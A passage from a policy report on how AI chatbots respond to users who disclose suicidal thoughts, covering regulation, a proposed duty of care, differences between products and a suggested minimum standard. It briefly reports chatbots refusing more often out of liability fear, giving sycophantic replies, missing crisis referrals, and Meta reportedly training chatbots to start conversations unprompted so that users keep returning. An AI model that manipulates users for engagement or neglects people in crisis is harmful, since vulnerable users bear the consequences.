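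State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI litigation, lists a December 2025 warning letter from 42 of them to companies including Anthropic, Character Technologies, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They called for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. The letter has no legal force, but Kentucky's suit shows that attorneys general are willing to go to court. It also went to an unusually broad group of companies, including makers of companion chatbots such as Replika and Nomi, who took little visible part in the industry's own attempts at a common standard.

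### Why most chatbots aren't medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence of safety before a company sells a medical device, which can include software. In November 2025, its advisory committee on digital health discussed devices that use generative AI to treat mental health conditions. The FDA had not yet authorised any. The committee can advise the agency on matters such as what evidence to demand and how to monitor a product after release, but it can't make rules.

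Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. An app that its maker promotes as a treatment for depression probably qualifies, but a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't, because its developer offers it for writing, research and conversation rather than for diagnosing or treating disease. NPR notes that ChatGPT and Claude are neither marketed nor regulated as healthcare technology, even though people use them for mental health support.

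A person could therefore make the same disclosure to the same model in both products, but only the treatment app would need FDA review. This gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. It also leaves much of the use of chatbots for mental health unreviewed. In a Bipartisan Policy Center survey that NPR cites, three in ten American adults said they use digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Treating every chatbot that people confide in as a medical device would cover that use, but it would also put a general writing assistant through a process meant for treatments.

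### The case for a statutory duty of care

Some advocates want Congress to write the duty into law instead of waiting for courts to define it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes requiring chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors when they design, develop and operate their products. Companies would also have to test for these harms and publish the results.

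The advocacy group mainly argues that voluntary safeguards are fragile. It says large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that companies have a financial interest in keeping users engaged. Even if the largest developers kept their promises, teenagers could move to chatbots with fewer protections. A statutory duty would also cover those chatbots.

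The proposal would also apply before anyone was hurt, so a company that skipped testing could be in breach before anyone in crisis had used its chatbot. A negligence suit normally begins after an injury, and the families then spend years arguing about whether the company owed them anything. California's private right to sue also depends on an injury.

The group suggests that such a duty would likely have led OpenAI to catch the weaknesses that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. That is uncertain, because OpenAI already tests its models on mental health conversations and might have judged the same results acceptable. Required testing would make the most difference if someone outside the company set the passing standard.

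One objection is that "reasonable care" doesn't tell a developer what its chatbot should do, for example, after a user declines a referral. Critics of liability also warn that developers who can't predict what a court will accept may make their chatbots refuse more often. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by adding a few specific duties to the general one, such as giving a crisis referral after a clear disclosure.

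A statute could settle whether a chatbot is a product and whether its maker owes a duty, but it couldn't override the First Amendment. The objections that Goldman and FIRE raise against the Garcia ruling would therefore partly apply to such a statute. A requirement to test a model seems easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a general duty that led courts to judge the content of conversations.

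A duty owed only to minors may require a company to find out which users are minors, and age checks raise their own constitutional question. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check requirement for pornography sites, so the First Amendment doesn't categorically prohibit mandatory age checks online, contrary to what Goldman had argued a month earlier. The decision doesn't settle whether a state or Congress could require checks for a general-purpose chatbot.

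The proposal would also leave out adults. Most users in the cases Frances and Pierre counted were over 18, as was Gavalas. Congress could extend the duty to everyone, but adults have a stronger claim than minors to discuss suicide freely and privately, so the law would have to define reasonable care differently for them.

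## Why is there no universal baseline?

The main reason no minimum standard binds every developer is that no body has authority over them all. The second is that products differ, so a safeguard that a developer builds into its own app often doesn't reach people who use the same model elsewhere. Limited evidence explains much of the disagreement about what to do after the first referral, but little of the failure to agree on the referral itself. Legal and commercial caution has slowed cooperation, and conflicting laws have mattered least so far. This ranking is a judgement, because nobody has measured these causes.

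### Thin evidence

Researchers can show which replies clinicians prefer, but not which ones make people safer. *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz, 2026) notes that clinical recommendations usually follow years of studies and consensus-building, while AI companies respond to problems as they arise.

A direct trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of people who disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot attempt suicide within a month, and a better reply would reduce this to 1.5%. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 10,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies besides the largest developers see that many people in crisis, and the company would have to contact participants again afterwards. The developer might well have replaced the model by the time the trial ended.

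Plausible ideas that haven't been tested in such trials can turn out to be wrong. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models responded to disclosures from three datasets. The riskier replies mainly gave too little attention to the disclosure, though some were refusals to engage. When told that a message expressed suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more, but their replies were not reliably safer. A rule that simply required chatbots to engage could therefore backfire.

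Uncertainty is probably not the main cause, because developers differ even where experts agree. Crisis referral is the best test, since almost everyone accepts it. The audit by Nepal and colleagues found that referral is nearly uniform after a plain disclosure to a bare model, but it is much less uniform in harder cases and finished products. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens with prompts covering a range of mental health conditions, and ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that three psychiatrists had already judged warranted. Models on DistressBench also missed many of the resource actions that clinicians had asked for.

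So models don't consistently follow even the practice that everyone accepts, and doubt about the right response can't be the main reason. The test is imperfect, because a model may fail to refer someone to help when it doesn't recognise the crisis, but that is a technical problem rather than a disagreement about what to do. Developers also haven't jointly committed to the part their models already do almost every time, though no gap in the evidence prevents them.

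Uncertainty matters much more once a user has refused help. Nobody knows how often a chatbot should repeat a referral, so a careful developer could choose either of the opposite approaches that Claude and Gemini take.

### Legal and competitive caution

Saltz and Leibowicz write that each company is developing safeguards largely in isolation, and that legal sensitivity and competition limit what companies share. A developer facing lawsuits over deaths has an obvious reason not to share its failures. This secrecy may harm users, since Leibowicz and Saltz argue that some companies are failing to adopt solutions that others have already found. Companies also separately consult the same small pool of clinicians and people with lived experience, which takes up more of those people's time.

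Companies do admit some failures, however. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that in its longer test scenarios about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 78% of the time. OpenAI has also published estimates of how often its models' replies don't fully comply with its guidelines.

These disclosures are evidence against the idea that legal fear keeps companies silent. But both companies published their figures alongside news of improvement (Anthropic's older Opus 4.1 had scored 56%), and companies can more easily admit a fault once a new model has reduced it. Each company also used its own test, so the figures don't show which one has the bigger problem. Fear of lawsuits and competitors probably affects what companies disclose more than whether they disclose anything.

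Companies could all promise to refer users to crisis services without revealing any conversations, so a shared minimum would require little disclosure. Their lawyers might still object to a promise that specific, because regulators can treat a broken public promise as deception, and a vague promise is harder to break.

Commercial interests could be a bigger obstacle to more ambitious rules. According to leaked documents cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Meta was training its chatbots to start conversations unprompted so that people would keep coming back. A company with that aim may not want its chatbot to hand users over to someone else, but adding a hotline number costs almost nothing. Legal and competitive caution therefore does more to explain why there are no shared data or warm handoffs than why there is no minimum standard for referrals.

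### What reaches the user of someone else's product

Suppose a small company builds a companion app on Claude through the API, and a user writes that they want to die. The model's training still affects the reply, but Anthropic's other safeguards may be absent. In its protocol, Anthropic describes automated detection in its "consumer facing application" and a banner on Claude.ai, but it doesn't promise either in products that other companies build. An operator that wants a classifier, a banner, the right hotline for the user's country or human reviewers has to provide them itself.

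The operator can also change the reply itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, says that operators take on responsibility for appropriate use within their platforms when they accept Anthropic's usage policies. Operators can restrict what Claude talks about. For example, Anthropic says Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even if a user asks.

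When a life is at risk, Claude should still refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the operator's instructions. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. But someone who describes self-injury that doesn't seem life-threatening might learn only that the app can't discuss it. On Claude.ai, the same person should get a sympathetic reply and probably a banner.

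OpenAI similarly promises more for its own product than for every use of its models. It says that ChatGPT provides localised crisis resources, but fewer rules apply wherever someone uses the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the rules that neither users nor operators can override as mostly prohibitive. An important exception is the duty to advise immediate help in imminent danger. These rules generally do more to stop a model from causing harm than to ensure that it helps.

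In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much a reply can depend on the product. They gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok an account of an injury after a fight and collected 30 replies from each under each condition. Through the API, none of the 120 replies asked whether the user was safe. In the text apps, Gemini asked in 28 of 30 replies, Claude in 23, GPT in four and Grok in none.

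Every reply in the text apps and through the API told the user to get medical care. In the voice apps, Claude and Gemini did so in 25 of 30 replies, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. Shorter replies don't fully explain the drop, since GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its written ones.

The study wasn't about suicide, and the apps and APIs ran different versions of the models. Its finding of zero safety questions doesn't carry over to suicide disclosures, because most first replies from the bare models in the audit by Nepal and colleagues included a safety question. The study still suggests that a developer can't assume its model will protect people equally well in every product.

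A developer has even less influence over an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. The developer can't see the conversations, add a banner or force an update, and whoever runs the model can retrain it. If someone runs it on a home computer for their own use, there may be no operator to provide safeguards.

The table shows who supplies each part of a response.

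| | Developer's own app | Another company's app, through an API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained behaviour** | Developer | Developer, though the operator can restrict it | Developer, unless someone retrains the model |
| **Classifier and banner** | Developer | Operator | Whoever runs the model, if anyone |
| **Local hotline** | Developer | Operator, or the model's best guess | Whoever runs the model, or the model's best guess |
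| **Human review** | Developer, if it offers any | Operator, if it has reviewers | Whoever runs the model, if they have reviewers |
| **Updates** | Developer | Developer releases them, and the operator may have to switch | Whoever runs the model |

Developers do give operators some tools, such as OpenAI's open-weight classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, which sorts content according to a written policy. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, welcomes this "bring your own policy" approach, which means users needn't adopt OpenAI's standards. The classifier is therefore useful to many kinds of companies, but two operators can use it and treat the same disclosure differently.

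OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for this classifier. They cover six areas, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges, but none is specifically about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI says the policies are a starting point and don't reflect all its internal safeguards. An operator that adopted the whole set would still need to write its own policy for disclosures.

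Some differences between products are justified. Common Sense Media reports that when it tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A general-purpose chatbot with a billion users would struggle to do the same. But Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that AI therapy apps were often no safer than general-purpose chatbots, and that apps involving licensed professionals did better.

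Product differences explain a lot of what users experience and are a good reason not to require the same full protocol everywhere. But they don't explain the lack of even a small shared minimum, since a tutoring app, a companion app and a general-purpose assistant can all show a crisis line number.

### Conflicting laws

Partnership on AI warns of contradictions between jurisdictions. The clearest is over contacting a relative, which China sometimes requires and EU privacy law may prohibit. A worldwide protocol would have to differ between jurisdictions on that point.

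A developer could, however, refer users to help without breaking any of these rules. Several American states require referral, China requires providers to encourage help-seeking, and the Australian, British and EU rules described earlier don't prohibit referral.

Conflicting laws are also unlikely to be the main cause, because developers had no shared minimum before any of these laws applied. The first of the state protocol laws took effect in New York in November 2025, and China's rules came later. Conflicts between laws may matter more as governments regulate the later stages of a response, such as alerts to family members or the police.

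### Nobody in charge

Partnership on AI can recommend practices but can't enforce them, and the American state laws mostly cover companion chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. Even a strong national regulator would have trouble enforcing its rules on a foreign developer whose open-weight model people have already downloaded.

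Legal requirements do seem to matter where they exist. California required operators of companion chatbots to publish details of a suicide and self-harm protocol, and Inflection AI wrote and published one. Without a similar requirement, developers can change or drop their referral practice with the next model. The newer models that Nepal and colleagues tested stopped recommending outside help sooner than their predecessors.

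The lack of a worldwide regulator can't fully explain why there is no universal baseline, since other industries have reached a minimum standard without one. The explanation can also become circular, because if nobody has the power to impose a universal rule, it is almost true by definition that nobody has imposed one.

### How three other fields reached a minimum

In 2010, Google began showing a suicide hotline above the results of some searches in the United States, although no law required it. Saltz and Leibowicz note that search engines have offered crisis resources as standard for more than a decade. A search engine only has to recognise certain queries and display a fixed box. It doesn't have to assess the person or continue a conversation, and a false alarm just shows the user a box they don't need. Ofcom recommended the practice to the largest search services in Britain long after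 Google introduced it.

A few companies also handled most searches, so their decisions reached most users. The biggest chatbot developers could have a similar effect through their own apps, but not through every product that runs on their models.

The World Health Organization published guidance for the news media on reporting suicide in 2000 and has since revised it with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Charities and press bodies have produced national versions. The central advice is to leave out details of the method, avoid sensational coverage and tell readers where to find help. Journalists give up little by following this advice because they can still report the death.

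In many places, news outlets can choose whether to follow guidance on reporting suicide. Most national newspapers in Britain have agreed to a code against giving excessive detail about methods, and their regulator can make a newspaper that breaks it publish the ruling. The guidance also had stronger evidence behind it than most chatbot rules do. Since the 1970s, researchers had found that suicides tended to rise after prominent coverage of a suicide.

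**Child-abuse images.** In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint that still matches if the image is slightly altered. Child-protection organisations, such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, keep lists of fingerprints of known abuse images. Companies can check uploads against these lists without exchanging the images.

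Microsoft offered the technology for free, which kept costs down. Much of the pressure to use it came from the law. Possessing these images is a crime, and American companies must report any they know about, though federal law doesn't require them to search. The system is again narrow, because fingerprint matching finds images that someone has already identified and can miss new ones.

In all three fields, the minimum was small enough to describe in a sentence or two. None required a company to judge how much danger a particular person was in. Clear authority helped most with abuse images, but search engines managed without it because the box was so easy to add.

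Crisis referral after a plain disclosure is the closest chatbot equivalent to the search box. Developers already have the technology for it, and several use ThroughLine's hotline directory, much as companies share lists of fingerprints. A ban on giving information about methods resembles the media guidelines. De-escalation has no good equivalent in these fields, because a fingerprint either matches or doesn't, while suicide risk may emerge gradually over many messages.

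Proposals for chatbots are often broader than the minimums that succeeded elsewhere. The Jed Foundation calls on every company building or deploying AI for young people to honour several "non-negotiable lines". Its ban on content about methods is fairly narrow, but it also demands a warm handoff to crisis services, which requires trained people ready to take over. A small operator could adopt the ban much sooner than the handoff.

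### Is variety useful?

While the evidence is weak, there is a good case for letting developers try different approaches. If every chatbot followed the same harmful rule, the damage would be widespread, and researchers would have no alternative to compare it with. Oregon's abandoned duty to interrupt, for instance, might have led every companion chatbot in the state to use the hard stop. Leibowicz and Saltz worry about "blunt, poorly-designed interventions" that fail the people who most need help. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own products.

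But people learn from variety only if someone compares the results. Claude and Gemini handle a refused referral in opposite ways, which could be the start of a useful experiment. No published study has followed their users to find out which approach helped more. Until one does, users bear the risks of these differences without anyone learning from them.

A minimum would still let companies experiment beyond it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media made a similar point about OpenAI's policies for teenagers, saying that they help set "a meaningful safety floor" and that developers can adapt and improve them. For disclosures, the floor could be two rules: never encourage or help with suicide or self-harm, and offer a working way to reach human help after a clear disclosure. One developer could then repeat the referral if the user refuses it, another could ask why the user refused, and a third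 could help with a safety plan.

The main danger is that companies would do only the minimum. An operator might add a hotline number to every reply and neglect the rest, particularly if regulators counted only referrals. The first rule would prevent some of this, since a reply that helped with a farewell note would break it even if it included a hotline number. Regulators and evaluators would also have to keep examining what companies do beyond the minimum.

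The minimum standard could also be wrong. Evidence that chatbot referrals lead people to call is weak, and some users find repeated referrals frustrating. Offering help once is a fairly safe requirement because it burdens the user so little. A duty to keep repeating the offer, or to contact someone else, would need much better evidence.

Any minimum standard would also have to specify who carries it out. A developer could train its model to offer help that operators can't switch off, and operators could supply the correct local crisis line number. With open weights, the developer would control only the version it releases, so the duty would have to fall on whoever offers the model to the public.
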